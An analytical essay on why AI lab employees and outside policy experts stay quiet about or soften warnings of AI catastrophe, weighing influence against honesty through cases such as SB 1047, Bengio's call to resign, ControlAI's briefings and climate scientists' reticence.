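The value of making a statement (S) and the value of the influence it puts at risk (I) must be measured in the same unit, such as a small fixed reduction in the chance of catastrophe. If I is 10 and the chance of losing that influence (q) is 0.3, the expected loss is 3, so the statement is worth making if S is 4 but not if S is 2. These numbers are invented, and nobody has measured the real ones.

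People who speak together should compare the total value of their statements with their total expected loss. In this example, a statement by one person alone is worth 1, and each person's influence is again worth 10.

| Who speaks | Chance that each loses influence | Value of speaking | Expected loss | Worth it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One person | 0.3 | 1 | 3 | No |
| Twelve people, whose statements simply add up | 0.3 | 12 | 36 | No |
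| Twelve people, who are harder to sideline | 0.05 | 12 | 6 | Yes |
| Twelve people, who together shift the lab's culture | 0.3 | 40 | 36 | Just |

Adding more people doesn't help by itself, because the value of speaking out and the loss of influence both grow twelvefold when twelve people speak instead of one. Speaking together helps if the company finds it harder to ignore twelve people than one, or if twelve statements are worth more than twelve times as much as one. Both seem plausible. A lab can easily stop inviting one researcher to meetings, but it would struggle to run its safety work without a dozen of its most respected staff.

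The table leaves out harm to the reputation of safety researchers, which concerns Nanda. If 50 colleagues who said nothing each had influence worth 10 and lost 2% of it, the total loss would grow by 10. In the third row it would rise from 6 to 16, and speaking would no longer be worth it.

People can also easily overestimate I, which should include only the influence that speaking would endanger. Suppose a researcher's influence is worth 10, but 8 of that comes from technical work that would continue whatever they said on a podcast. Only 2 is then at risk, so the expected loss falls from 3 to 0.6, and a statement worth 1 becomes worthwhile.

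The former OpenAI and DeepMind employee also suggested that if a company punished someone for an obviously reasonable statement, even the punishment would do some good, because the injustice would alert the public. That is a fair point about dismissal, but it applies less well to the penalties Nanda expected, such as losing permission to go on podcasts, which few newspapers would report.

Estimates of I are also likely to be self-serving. Someone might reach 10 by assuming a 10% chance of being present for a critical decision, a 10% chance of changing it, and a value of 1,000 if they do. If the chance of changing the decision is really 2%, I is only 2. Nobody can check such a guess for years, and a high one lets the person making it keep an interesting and very well-paid job. *The Siren Song of the Inside Game* (Douglas, 2026) argues that the field's funding and prestige also favour working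 with the labs over criticising them, for example by putting a premium on having a mentor at a frontier lab. A researcher's friends in the field may therefore be poor judges of the estimate too.

The comparison treats honesty as just a means to an end. Many people think they owe the public a true account of a danger to everyone's lives, even if a misleading one would have slightly better results. This was partly why Soares was uncomfortable with people hiding their views to keep influence, which he called "really sketchy", though he did not think it was necessarily wrong. A duty of honesty would not require every employee to seek out a journalist, but it would count much more heavily against someone who gives cheerful interviews about safety research while privately expecting disaster.

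Nor does the formula say whether the employee should be doing the job at all.

### Bengio's call to leave

A week after the news of OpenAI's dismissals, Yoshua Bengio took up that question in *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (October 2026), addressed to the researchers he had trained and those who had trained on his work. He granted that there were real reasons to stay, above all access to information and resources that the public lacks. But he thought safety efforts at the companies were not slowing a dangerous race enough, and sometimes conflicted with the companies' main goal of making the next model easier to ship. If safety work mostly helps a company release a more powerful model sooner, an employee's influence could do more harm than good.

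As a warning, Bengio described how, for years, he had played down colleagues' arguments that the field was building something unsafe, "believing what I needed to believe" so that he could continue work he loved. He also quoted Jacob Coxon, who said many of his former colleagues had accepted the race as a fact and tried only to make their own work as safe as possible. People who think this way have given up on influencing the company's direction, so the argument for keeping quiet hardly applies to them.

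Coxon had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic. In his resignation post, which Financial Express' *‘I resigned from Anthropic’* (2026) quotes, he wrote that many people at OpenAI had not deeply absorbed what was at stake. He said people at Anthropic understood it, but believed that nobody else would act responsibly and so they had to get there first. This belief applies the first premise of the influence argument to a whole company.

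Bengio had something to gain from persuading employees to resign. He founded LawZero, a nonprofit that aims to build AI that is safe by design, and he wrote that it and similar groups lacked time "and people like you". Canada and Germany had just committed more than $200 million to LawZero's work. His interest doesn't make him wrong, and these groups would give some of those who leave somewhere to go. Buteau and Bagiński wanted employees to speak out and were willing for them to stay, whereas an employee could do what Bengio asked by resigning without telling the public anything.

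The blogger Scott Alexander made the most developed case against such calls in his essay "Against SURA" (SURA stands for "stop unilaterally, raise awareness"). According to thezvi's *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused* (2026), Alexander thinks a global pause would be best but probably won't happen. He argues that humanity's survival would then depend on how seriously the leading labs took safety, and that those labs would be worse prepared if everyone who cared about safety had left. He puts the overall chance of disaster at about 25%, and thinks a really good version of the plan without a pause would work at least 90% of the time.

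Thezvi agrees that many of the good outcomes probably lie in worlds without a pause, and calls this Alexander's strongest point. Losing all the safety staff would put the labs in trouble, but thezvi thinks that one more employee leaving while raising the alarm could well do good, even without a pause. Oliver Habryka, another critic, found it "extremely wild" to expect that one side could solve the safety problem with a lead of six to twelve months. This is probably the main point of disagreement, because influence inside the leading lab is worth a great deal if safety work done in the middle of a race can succeed, and little if it can't.

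In *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026), Vitalik Buterin objects that Alexander's plan is hard to distinguish in practice from an ordinary arms race. In both, people who believe they are the good guys build dangerous AI as fast as they can to get it before someone worse does. The objection seems stronger against staff who make models more capable than against those who test them for dangerous behaviour, though Bengio would reply that the tests help the company release its models.

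Nanda had answered a similar proposal a year earlier. Soares thought lawmakers would be startled if every alignment researcher resigned in protest. Nanda agreed that this could have some impact but doubted it would stop the labs from claiming to work on safety. Much ordinary training work is getting a model to do what its developers want, and a company could easily call the people who do it alignment researchers.

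Lab employees have options between staying quietly and leaving for good. In *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (2026), Joe Benton announced a move to the evaluator METR. Benton thinks competition pushes every frontier company to spend too little on safety, which limits what a careful employee can do. METR's researchers have worked inside OpenAI, which suggests that people who leave a lab can keep some access to what labs are doing.

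Alexander's *AI Company Employees Should Unionize* (2026) proposes that worried employees stay and organise. He argues that if a dozen top researchers threatened to walk out, the company would want to negotiate, because it couldn't easily replace them. US labour law also protects two or more employees who act together over working conditions, which can include auditing rules and the staffing of safety teams. Staff who struck over a safety issue unrelated to their workplace would lose that protection and have to rely on being hard to replace.

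Organised employees at two labs could also promise each other to refuse the same dangerous design, so that neither company would have to worry about the other building it first. Alexander admits that such a deal might be borderline legal. He thinks the employees' bargaining power may not last, since AI could start to make the researchers obsolete as soon as 2027.

### Evidence that inside influence changes decisions

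The argument depends on the first premise, and there is little public evidence for it. Convincing evidence would be a case in which a lab planned something risky, employees objected in private, and the lab changed its plans because of them. Nanda wrote that he was pushing Google DeepMind to be safer in various targeted ways, but he did not name a decision that had changed as a result. Such cases may well exist without being publicly known, because successful private persuasion leaves little trace and confidentiality agreements often prevent staff from describing it.

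In the best-documented reversals, the pressure was public or collective. OpenAI dropped its exit terms only after Vox revealed them, although its team already knew about the equity clause. The mass threat to resign that got Sam Altman reinstated in 2023 shows how much power employees have when most of them want the same thing, although it had nothing to do with safety. It also shows the limits of formal authority, since the board members who had dismissed him could not keep him out.

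Employees also need to know what their company is doing in order to influence it. Wiblin says Anthropic privately circulated a draft federal law under which only the Commerce Secretary, through a single court in Washington, could halt the training of a dangerous model. Each order would expire after 45 days, and the government would have to prove its whole case again to renew it. Wiblin complains that the secrecy made it very hard for insiders or outsiders to object. After the text leaked and critics attacked it online, Anthropic said it would rewrite the part that overrides state laws, though by Wiblin's reading states still could not halt training themselves.

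Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *Anthropic Researcher’s Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye*, report that attention to AI risk surged within days of Coxon's resignation and rose further when the heads of frontier labs called for a slowdown. The resignation may not have caused those calls, since Anthropic's chief executive had already signed the July statement about controlling the pace of AI. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, notes that others had left labs with similar warnings, but that this time key staff still at Anthropic publicly endorsed the message. One of them, Evan Hubinger, wrote that the company had no plan for making superintelligence safe and was not on track to find one. The warning may have been more credible because some who agreed with it had stayed at the company.

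These examples probably overstate the advantage of public pressure, because successful private persuasion rarely makes the news. Public pressure and private persuasion also depend on each other. If companies give way to criticism partly because they fear losing staff, as Wiblin thinks, they would have less to fear once everyone who cared about safety had left. They also have little to fear from worried employees who would never leave or speak out.

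Employees could test the first premise. Buteau and Bagiński suggest asking how surprised one would be to end up "just getting along" instead of pushing for change as hard as planned. A researcher could write down each January which decisions they hope to affect, then review the list in December. Outside evaluators with access to a lab could test the premise on a larger scale by counting how many internal objections led to a change and publishing the number without the details.

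## Why outside experts soften or withhold warnings

Academics and policy analysts who have never worked for a frontier lab have no exit agreement to break or unvested shares to lose, but they may still say less than they believe. Charbel-Raphaël Segerie runs CeSIA, a French AI safety think tank, and has spent two years talking to officials in Europe and at international bodies. In *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* (2026), Segerie writes that almost all the think tanks whose members discuss existential risk freely in private obscure the message in public.

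Around ten civil society organisations, most of which had signed a public call for red lines on AI, drafted a joint submission to an international consultation. The final text named no specific risk, not even cyberattacks. The organisations hoped it would gain them access to officials, and worried that senior officials who disagreed about one risk would dismiss the whole submission. CeSIA pushed for two weeks to name the risks, then declined to sign and sent its own submission. CeSIA had itself removed a page about risks from its website after someone persuaded it to do so during a redesign. Segerie now considers that a mistake.

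### Respectability and access

Many outside experts fear that officials will stop listening to them if they voice their concerns. OliviaJ, who works on AI policy in Washington, discussed this in *Integrity in AI Governance and Advocacy*, a 2023 dialogue with Oliver Habryka. OliviaJ had heard second-hand that someone's congressional office took them less seriously after they brought up existential risk. Other staffers had said that the subject wouldn't be well received, but they cited no specific evidence.

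OliviaJ also had a practical difficulty: explaining how an AI might take over takes a long time, and many steps separate that idea from a particular policy. In a short meeting, it is tempting to mention the main worry briefly and spend the time on terrorists and cyberattacks, which are real dangers and quicker to explain. But OliviaJ thought that the usual talk of balancing innovation and safety "doesn't sound like someone who thinks we all might die".

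The stigma was worse in universities until recently. David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, told Transformer that most academics used to write off research on existential risk as "very fringe". Naomi Saphra, who studies the inner workings of AI models at Harvard, compared their suspicion to how people feel when someone tries to recruit them to a religion. Young researchers who needed those academics to approve a job or a grant had a reason to keep quiet.

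Experts also pressure one another to hold back. Eli Tyre, who had talked to policy staff while helping to evaluate a grant, described this in a reply to *Lying is Cowardice, not Strategy*, a 2023 essay by Connor Leahy and Gabriel Alfour. In his hypothetical example, enthusiastic newcomers arrive in Washington, propose a licensing scheme for AI and reveal that they don't know how Congress works. The staffers are polite to them but laugh about it later. When an established group proposes a similar scheme six months later, the staffers already associate the idea with fools. People who have spent years earning trust therefore discourage newcomers from talking to officials, and Tyre guessed that they also discourage talk that sounds like science fiction. Staying quiet is thus partly a way to protect other people's work, which a blunt speaker can damage along with their own.

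Tyre thought the danger was real but suspected that experts were keeping the Overton window from moving by all staying inside it. Like OliviaJ, Tyre had heard second-hand about someone in Washington who lost standing after speaking openly about AI takeover. Both may have heard the same story, so their accounts are weak evidence of how officials react.

Segerie fears losing access more than looking silly. International institutions invite CeSIA to technical and diplomatic meetings partly because they consider it serious, and they are less welcoming to pure advocates. Segerie suggests that cautious organisations invite other speakers who will name the risks. At side events during the international AI summits, AI Safety Connect has had officials listen to a talk by Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who puts the chance of doom at 99.999%, a number the hosts don't have to endorse.

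### False alarms and uncertain odds

An expert may also worry about being wrong. A commenter who did not work on AI, responding to a later essay by Alfour, found the arguments for catastrophe quite solid but also noticed that many people thought them absurd. To the commenter, any thorough way of stopping AGI seemed to require controls on hardware, software and perhaps private life, and they hated the thought of helping to bring those about "for no good reason".

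Even an accurate warning will often look like a false alarm afterwards. If an expert correctly puts the chance of a catastrophe by 2035 at 10%, there is a 90% chance that none will happen by then. Critics can then accuse the expert of raising a false alarm, and governments may be harder to persuade just as more dangerous systems appear. The problem is worst for warnings with a date. An expert could avoid much of it by saying that nobody knows when the danger will come but that preparations take years. Segerie also wants experts to publish predictions about earlier signs of danger, so they can build credibility before any disaster.

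Experts who are sure that AI poses a serious risk can still sound vague about it because they don't know how likely a catastrophe is. Nate Soares, who co-wrote a book calling for a global halt, suggested this in the comments on his post *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (2025). He said people in the field argue over whether the chance of AI killing everyone is about 25% or above 90%, and hesitate between the two figures when an elected official asks how bad things look, although either would normally count as an emergency. Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research doubted that this was a common reason, and said he didn't know anyone who spoke to officials without conviction because of it.

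Another participant gave a better reason for hesitating. Someone who puts the risk at 25% can imagine many futures in which a campaign to stop AI makes things much worse, and so can't honestly say only that AI development should stop. The participant compared this to leftists in Iran who argued that the Shah's regime should end, and who had a point, but a great deal depended on how it ended. In reply, someone observed that people with such views often wish AI development would stop but tell outsiders that stopping is naive, so the outsiders never learn that these people are afraid.

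### Funding and the side effects of warnings

Money can influence researchers even when no one threatens to withdraw it. In *AI Risk Skepticism*, Yampolskiy (2021) recounts that after a paper on deliberately malicious AI appeared, some senior researchers contacted its authors out of concern about its effect on the development and funding of AI research. Yampolskiy also lists "Keep it Quiet" among the common objections to discussing AI risk.

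Funders can also favour quieter work within AI safety. Segerie estimates that US AI governance has about 3.6 researchers for every advocate. He thinks funders see research as safer because a failed paper only wastes effort, while failed advocacy may backfire. When Alfour was raising money for ControlAI, a group that campaigns against superintelligence, people often asked why he didn't run a less problematic project. Both men lead or help to lead advocacy work and would gain if funders changed their minds. But a think tank can easily tell from the list of successful grants what to avoid saying.

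Some experts fear that a warning will advertise the technology, since telling a government that AI may soon be powerful enough to take over also tells it that AI may soon be very powerful. OliviaJ tentatively leaned towards approving requests to stay quiet for fear that governments would speed up AI development. Segerie describes a related argument by Richard Ngo, that raising awareness without concrete proposals can lead people to race or to found new labs, as happened with OpenAI. Warnings can also sound like marketing. When Segerie talked to ministers' staff about Mythos, a powerful Anthropic model, some asked whether it was "just hype".

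Others think that talk of extinction draws attention away from harm that AI is already doing. AlgorithmWatch's *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) argues that such talk directs attention to imagined catastrophes, that the speculative assumption that AGI will exist becomes a premise for every other policy choice, and that precise-looking probabilities hide ignorance. An expert who worried about both extinction and unfair welfare algorithms might play down extinction to keep attention on the algorithms, though AlgorithmWatch itself isn't withholding anything by making this argument. False precision is a good reason to leave out a probability, but a weaker one for not mentioning the worry at all.

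### The dispute over SB 1047

Some experts soften their warnings because they believe modest proposals pass more easily. Soares had friends who helped draft SB 1047, a California bill that, in his description, more or less required AI companies to file annual safety reports. He advised them to say explicitly that AI threatened human extinction and to propose rules strong enough to prevent it. They chose a milder bill, and the legislature weakened it further before passing it. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024.

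One of the drafters concluded that Soares's advice had been completely wrong, because the bill had been slightly too controversial and watering it down a little more might have saved it.

Soares drew the opposite lesson from what politicians said about regulating AI. Senator Ted Cruz said regulation would set the United States behind China, and J.D. Vance said it would entrench the large technology companies. Neither was talking about extinction. Soares concluded that politicians had mistaken the bill for ordinary regulation of a promising industry. He thought the bill's mildness was partly to blame, because people who really believed that everyone might die would hardly ask for annual reports, and listeners who notice the mismatch suspect another motive.

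The veto can't settle which theory is right, because the drafter's is about a milder bill and Soares's is about a blunter one, and California tried neither. If both theories implied a 60% chance that the actual bill would be vetoed, someone who started out thinking them equally likely should still think so after the veto. Even if the drafter's theory implied a 70% chance and Soares's only 50%, the veto would raise the probability of the drafter's theory from 50% to just 58%. The politicians' remarks don't help much more, since opponents of regulation might have said the same about a bill that mentioned extinction throughout.

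The two sides also wanted different things from SB 1047. Soares recalled telling the drafters that his version would be less likely to pass but would do more good for the public debate, though he admitted this memory might be hindsight. He thought the actual bill had done somewhere between no good and considerable harm, because it implied that annual reports could deal with the problem. Shlegeris thought the bill would have reduced the risk of an AI takeover, and that a stronger one would have been easier to attack. He asked who would have switched from opposing the bill to supporting it because it was stronger, since the AI companies and investors who had lobbied against it surely would not have.

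That question is hard for Soares to answer if the aim was to pass a law. California has since enacted SB 53, which requires large developers to publish and follow safety frameworks. A fairly modest law can therefore pass there, which gives the drafter's view some support. But its passage is little evidence about whether such laws lead politicians to underestimate the danger, which was Soares's main complaint.

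### How audiences react to blunt warnings

Soares published *A case for courage* in June 2025, while seeking endorsements for the book. By courage he meant saying plainly what one thinks the real problem is, which one can do politely. Someone who thinks superintelligence is the main danger falls short of this if they tell an official only that terrorists might use AI to make bioweapons. People building superintelligence can meet the standard by saying that every AI company, including their own, should ideally shut down.

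He described a dinner with an elected official where he had urged the other guests to speak their minds. Their boldest warning was that future AI might help Iran make nuclear material. The official replied with a much bigger worry, fearing that AI would improve itself and wipe out humanity, in a process that could start within three years.

Soares's main evidence was the response to the book. He thought he and his co-author, Eliezer Yudkowsky, had approached only seven national security professionals. Five gave strong praise, one gave a qualified statement, and one said they had no time. Most of the people they approached through a slight personal connection, such as the economist Ben Bernanke and the actor Stephen Fry, also offered an endorsement. The SB 1047 drafter said the endorsements were "slightly breaking" their model of the Overton window.

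Soares reported that celebrities seldom replied to unsolicited emails. He said most people working in AI declined to comment, as did most elected officials, including some who praised the book privately. The authors had tried to keep a table of every attempt, but it "quickly devolved into chaos".

Five of the seven security professionals gave strong praise, but the authors chose whom to approach. Even in a random sample, that result would be compatible with anywhere from 29% to 96% of such people giving strong praise. Nobody sent a milder book to seven similar people, so the endorsements don't show that bluntness worked better than caution. Praising a book as important is also much easier than voting for what it proposes. The result does count against the prediction that respectable people would recoil from the subject. But as the drafter pointed out, a good reception in 2025 doesn't show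 that SB 1047 should have been blunter in 2023.

Shlegeris explained the warmer reception differently. He thought the Overton window in Washington had shifted almost entirely because AI had become more capable. Soares replied that congressional staff had already been receptive in the summer of 2023, and that people speaking bluntly had caused much of the shift since then.

They also disagreed about tone. Soares wanted people to share their concerns as if they were obvious and sensible. Shlegeris agreed that speakers shouldn't seem ashamed, but thought it a mistake to treat a claim as obvious when it is far from obvious to the audience. He thought listeners might wonder whether the speaker was an ideologue or took them for idiots, and might feel unable to ask why anyone would believe the claim. He tries to signal which claims are easier to accept, such as "AI is a huge deal", and which need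 more argument, such as the idea that an AI might want to take people's possessions. He learned this partly from a blog post that criticised one of his talks for presenting claims as more obvious than they were to the audience. Soares accepted that speakers should consider what their listeners already believe, and said he didn't want anyone to feign certainty.

Another commenter thought the advice would also work for people with milder views. An expert who rejects the claim that superintelligence would kill everyone could still say, without embarrassment, that the threat is real and society should do more about it.

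Alfour wrote in *The Spectre haunting the "AI Safety" Community* (2026) that many experts had warned ControlAI that it could not talk to politicians about extinction, superintelligence or binding regulation. Some recommended that it focus on "current issues" instead. ControlAI raised these subjects anyway, and in little more than a year it briefed more than 150 British lawmakers and won the support of 112. In January 2026 the House of Lords held two debates, one on extinction risk from AI and one on a possible international moratorium on superintelligence. Alfour accused policy organisations of constantly finding respectable alternatives to telling lawmakers the truth, which he attributes to a mixture of fear, cleverness and self-interest that he calls the "spectre".

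Critics replied that signing a statement takes little commitment. By one commenter's count, only 35 of the 112 signatories were among the 650 members of the House of Commons, about 5%. The others sat in the House of Lords or in the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish assemblies. The commenter searched for public remarks on AI by five of the 35 and found that only one had spoken about superintelligence. The statement was also fairly mild. As the commenter quoted it, the signatories noted that scientists and company heads had called preventing extinction a priority, said that superintelligent AI would compromise security, and asked the government to keep its promise of binding regulation. That same month, 33 members of the Commons backed a motion about the harm chatbots might do to children.

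The commenter also defended the technical organisations that Alfour had criticised. The one speech on superintelligence relied heavily on experiments by Apollo, a group that tests AI models for dangerous behaviour. Segerie, who does similar work in France, was more impressed by the 112 signatures.

If ControlAI had been advised that politicians would refuse to listen, its campaign is good evidence against that advice. It is weak evidence that blunt briefings lead to laws or work better than quieter ones. ControlAI had itself run a campaign against deepfakes, which Habryka suspected was really an attempt to slow AI down. Alfour denied that the deepfake campaign was misleading.

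Segerie found almost no systematic research on which messages work. The main exception, a 2025 report by Seismic, suggests that people may come to worry about catastrophe through things they already care about, such as jobs or mental health. An expert who starts with those subjects might therefore be teaching well rather than withholding a warning, provided that they eventually discuss catastrophe too.

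### Whether tactical vagueness is lying

Leahy and Alfour objected on moral as well as tactical grounds. In their 2023 essay, they defined lying to include hiding one's beliefs in ways that predictably lead people to believe false things, whatever the intention. They had met many people who thought stopping progress towards AGI would be great but infeasible, and who therefore promoted something milder without mentioning that they would welcome a stop. These people said they needed to be tactical to gain influence, but Leahy and Alfour called the practice "lying for personal gain".

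Leahy and Alfour's main example was the responsible scaling policy, a company's promise to take stronger precautions as its models become more dangerous. Supporters presented such policies as a pragmatic middle ground between halting AI development and doing nothing. Leahy and Alfour said that AI companies then countered calls for a halt by pointing out that even safety experts accepted further progress. They accused Paul Christiano, a researcher who had helped develop the idea, of "the loudest silence".

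Christiano replied that he had never hidden his views. He often said that building AI later and more slowly would reduce the risk, and usually added that this would be costly and politically difficult, so he expected a slowdown to require clearer evidence of danger.

Ryan Greenblatt thought the essay had misread what its targets believed. He offered some rough estimates, which he said he had not considered carefully:

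| Scenario | Greenblatt's estimate of the chance of doom |
|---|---|
| Overall | 35% |
| The US government orders a pause in scaling up AI models in 2024 | 25% |
| A good US regulator, created by law in 2024, enforces something like responsible scaling policies | 5% |
| Countries agree to pause all AI-related progress, including hardware, for at least ten years | 3% |

Someone with these estimates could sincerely campaign for the regulator, because it would remove far more of the risk than the simple pause and would be easier to achieve than the international one. Greenblatt compared this to supporting a cut in nuclear weapons without mentioning that world peace would be better. He defended only silence about a halt, and agreed that people and organisations should state their views on the risk clearly, which here would include the 35%.

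Other replies disputed the essay's definition of lying. Daniel Filan pointed out that he took iron supplements once a week and that people who hadn't heard about it would assume he didn't, so by the essay's definition he was lying to nearly everyone he met. An omission is deceptive only if the audience could reasonably expect to hear the missing fact, and the essay didn't explain when an expert has a duty to volunteer an opinion. Alfour held to his definition in a follow-up, *On Lies and Liars*, where he called it disappointing that readers insisted that lies of omission are not lies.

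Many policy staff talked about AI-designed bioweapons when they were more worried about AI takeover. Tyre did not count this as lying, because they did believe that bioweapons were a real risk. Tyre would count it as lying if someone asked them directly about takeover and they implied that the risk was lower than they thought.

Habryka thought that Jason Matheny, then head of the research organisation RAND, did not give his real views on AGI risk at a Senate hearing. Senator Gary Peters had mentioned catastrophic projections and asked what risk AGI posed and how likely it was to matter soon. Matheny began his answer with "I don't know", said the question was really difficult, and turned to practical measures such as audits. Arthur Conmy first read the answer as uncertainty about timing, but after hearing how the other witnesses had responded, he agreed that Matheny seemed to have deliberately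 avoided discussing the risk. They could not know what Matheny privately believed, and "I don't know" may have been the truth. Tyre suggested that an adviser could say they didn't know how likely a catastrophe was, but that after years of following the subject they found the concern credible.

Eric Neyman, who worked for Christiano, argued that the accusation of bad faith also did harm, because once people treat each other's words as calculated moves, they can no longer learn anything from the conversation. He also asked whether Leahy and Alfour were connected to ControlAI, which was then campaigning against responsible scaling policies and had not at first said who ran it. The group later named an employee of Conjecture, Leahy's company, as its director.

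Evan Hubinger of Anthropic treated the danger of AI and the policy response to it as separate questions. He said publicly that he would press a magic button to stop progress towards AGI for 50 years, but he didn't think a generic government pause would be good policy. He thought climate scientists had helped their cause by saying climate change was a real risk, and that pressure on them to endorse shrinking the economy had hurt it.

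### The comparison with climate science

Climate scientists have argued about their own reticence for decades. In *Scientific reticence and sea level rise*, Hansen (2007), a NASA climate scientist, described giving evidence in a lawsuit that carmakers had brought against California's air regulator. He had said that the sea would probably rise by more than a metre this century if greenhouse gas emissions kept growing. The carmakers' lawyer asked him to identify glaciologists who publicly agreed, and added, "Name one!" He couldn't do it on the spot, although he had sensed deep concern in his conversations and emails with scientists in the field.

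The climate scientist James Hansen thought that scientists had more to gain from caution than from raising an alarm. When John Mercer warned in 1978 that the West Antarctic ice sheet might disintegrate, the scientists who called the warning alarmist seemed to gain more authority than he did. After Hansen published a paper in 1981 on the likely effects of burning fossil fuels, the US Department of Energy reversed a decision to fund his research and criticised parts of the paper. In the late 1980s, scientists at a conference told a journalist that in a secret ballot most of them would say greenhouse warming was probably under way. It bothered them that Hansen was telling Congress "things that we are reluctant to say ourselves".

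That last remark is unusually direct evidence of withholding, because the scientists admitted it. The evidence about sea level is weaker. Hansen conceded that he could not prove that glaciologists were being reticent, and some may just have disagreed with him. As an illustration, he supposed that melting ice sheets would add 1 cm to sea level between 2005 and 2015 and that the amount would double every decade. After nine decades the total would be

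1 + 2 + 4 + … + 256 = 511 cm,

or about five metres. With a doubling time of 20 years, the same 90 years would bring only about half a metre. Hansen said that he couldn't prove the ten-year figure was right, and a glaciologist who declined to endorse it in public might have had equally good scientific reasons to decline in private.

In *Climate change prediction* (2013), Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues had better data because by then they could compare old projections with what had happened. They drew on earlier reviews of reports by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the body that assesses climate research for governments. In 2001 the IPCC projected that the sea would rise by less than 2 mm a year, but from 1993 to 2006 it rose by 3.3 mm a year. Arctic summer sea ice also shrank much faster than the models had predicted, and the projections left out greenhouse gases from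 thawing permafrost. Temperature projections were more accurate. The IPCC's first report had overestimated both warming and sea level rise, so not all the errors were underestimates.

Brysse and colleagues suggested that scientists tend to err "on the side of least drama". Scientists value restraint and detachment, so they demand more evidence for an alarming conclusion than for a dull one. They may also fear that opponents will accuse them of exaggerating. Brysse and colleagues acknowledged other possible explanations, such as the difficulty of predicting a nonlinear system.

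A scientist who errs on the side of least drama may believe the low estimate and so withhold nothing. The policy staff in Tyre's account believe the alarming version but give their audience a milder one. Hansen's conference is therefore closer than this habit to what Segerie and Tyre described.

The climate record also can't show whether AI experts are underestimating the danger. Brysse and colleagues could compare a projected sea-level rise of 2 mm a year with a measured 3.3 mm, but nobody can check an estimate of extinction risk against past outcomes. AI may also leave less time to correct mistakes. Yampolskiy compares a sudden leap to superintelligence to global temperatures rising by 100 degrees in a week. And a government that hears about superintelligence may want to build it first, whereas a climate scientist who warned governments in the 1980s had little reason to fear that they would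 respond by burning more coal.

Campaigners can also overcorrect by denying uncertainty. Asterisk's *Merchants of Certainty* argues that the climate movement went from accepting uncertainty to trying to deny it, even though uncertainty about how bad the damage would be was already reason enough to cut emissions. An AI expert who can't choose between a 5% and a 50% chance of catastrophe could tell lawmakers about that uncertainty.

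## Expecting no effect and waiting for others to speak

Some people would accept the risks of a public warning if they thought it would do any good. They expect rival companies or other countries to keep building the technology whatever anyone says, or they think others have already given the warning. Some hold back because they think few colleagues share their worry. All these reasons depend on beliefs about other people, so they can weaken quickly once somebody speaks. Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in September 2026 seemed to weaken them.

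### "It's happening anyway"

NDTV's *AI Could Kill All Humans* calls the race between companies perhaps the most important reason people who fear AI still build it. Like the Anthropic staff whom Coxon described, they expect someone less responsible to build it if they don't. Some also fear that rivals would secretly break any agreement. Samuel Marks, who leads a safety team at Anthropic, wrote in a post that Nolan quotes that companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of "less responsible" competitors.

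The belief that rivals will carry on is an argument for continuing the work. It becomes an argument for silence only if one assumes that a warning can affect only the speaker's own company, so the most it could do is let a worse company take the lead. That may be true of a complaint to a manager, but a warning to lawmakers could lead to rules that bind every company in the country. Someone who thinks no company will stop alone has even more reason to want such rules. The belief therefore counts more against raising concerns internally than against disclosing them publicly.

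Competition carries more weight as a reason when the rivals are abroad. The Irish Times notes that Chinese start-ups have produced competitive models, so American companies might fall behind if they slowed down. The companies also feared antitrust trouble if they agreed to pause together. President Trump has dismissed the need for a slowdown, arguing that American labs would lose to China, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Has Been Very Bad For The World* (2026).

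Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, told Reuters that AI companies overestimate how far stopping is purely a coordination problem, and that they could stop unilaterally. The Czech technology site SMARTmania reports the remark in *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*. His claim is hard to check because no leading lab has stopped long enough for anyone to see what its rivals would do.

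People can also come to expect no effect after raising concerns that changed nothing. *为什么顶尖的AI研究员，开始纷纷叛逃自己所在的公司？* (2026), a post on the Chinese blog 不懂经, retells New York Magazine's interviews with eight people who had left frontier labs. One complaint was that leaders listened earnestly, promised to change and then did nothing. Alex Turner had a similar experience at Google DeepMind before he resigned over a Pentagon contract that, he said, lacked binding limits on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. According to NDTV, he had reportedly gathered more than 250 employees behind a petition and sent the leadership a 25-page alternative. Google says it still opposes using AI for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight and for domestic mass surveillance. Turner concluded that he should leave and speak publicly, but a colleague who watched this might well lapse into acquiescent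 silence.

### Warnings that others have already given

By the summer of 2026, so many people had publicly warned about AI that an employee thinking of going public could reasonably wonder what one more warning would add. In 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had agreed that the risk of extinction from AI should rank alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Geoffrey Hinton had put the chance of extinction at 10% to 20%, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had given a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly", according to Axios. Several researchers had also issued warnings when they resigned.

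One counterexample to the expectation that speaking out has no effect is Jacob Coxon, who reached an audience of more than 100 million in September. Fortune (2026) observed that more senior and better-credentialed people had said much the same at least four times since 2023, and that the argument had not obviously changed. People inside the field had heard the odds so often that they probably overestimated how many outsiders had heard them too.

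Some people who expected to be ignored may still have judged their chances correctly. One warning spread widely after at least four quieter ones, which is a success rate of at most one in five, and that count omits any warnings too obscure for a journalist to remember. A researcher who made a careful guess in August would have expected a few days of attention at most. Still, the researcher would have had a small chance of reaching 100 million people, which is very different from having no chance of reaching anyone.

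Insiders, like outside experts, may also fear that a warning will sound like marketing. Axios reported that many people took Evan Hubinger's statement in support of Coxon as either a communications blunder or deliberate "fear marketing" before the company's share listing. Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind has invited viewers of a filmed interview to be suspicious because a lab pays her. Someone who expects this reaction has a reason to let people without a lab salary speak instead, although those people usually know less.

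### Believing oneself alone

Pluralistic ignorance can keep a group quiet even if most of its members agree. The psychologists Deborah Prentice and Dale Miller published the best-known demonstration in 1993, using students' attitudes to drinking at Princeton University. In one study, 132 undergraduates rated how comfortable they felt with the drinking habits of students there, from 1 (not at all) to 11 (very), and then how comfortable the average student felt. Their own comfort averaged about 5.3, but they put the average student at about 7.0.

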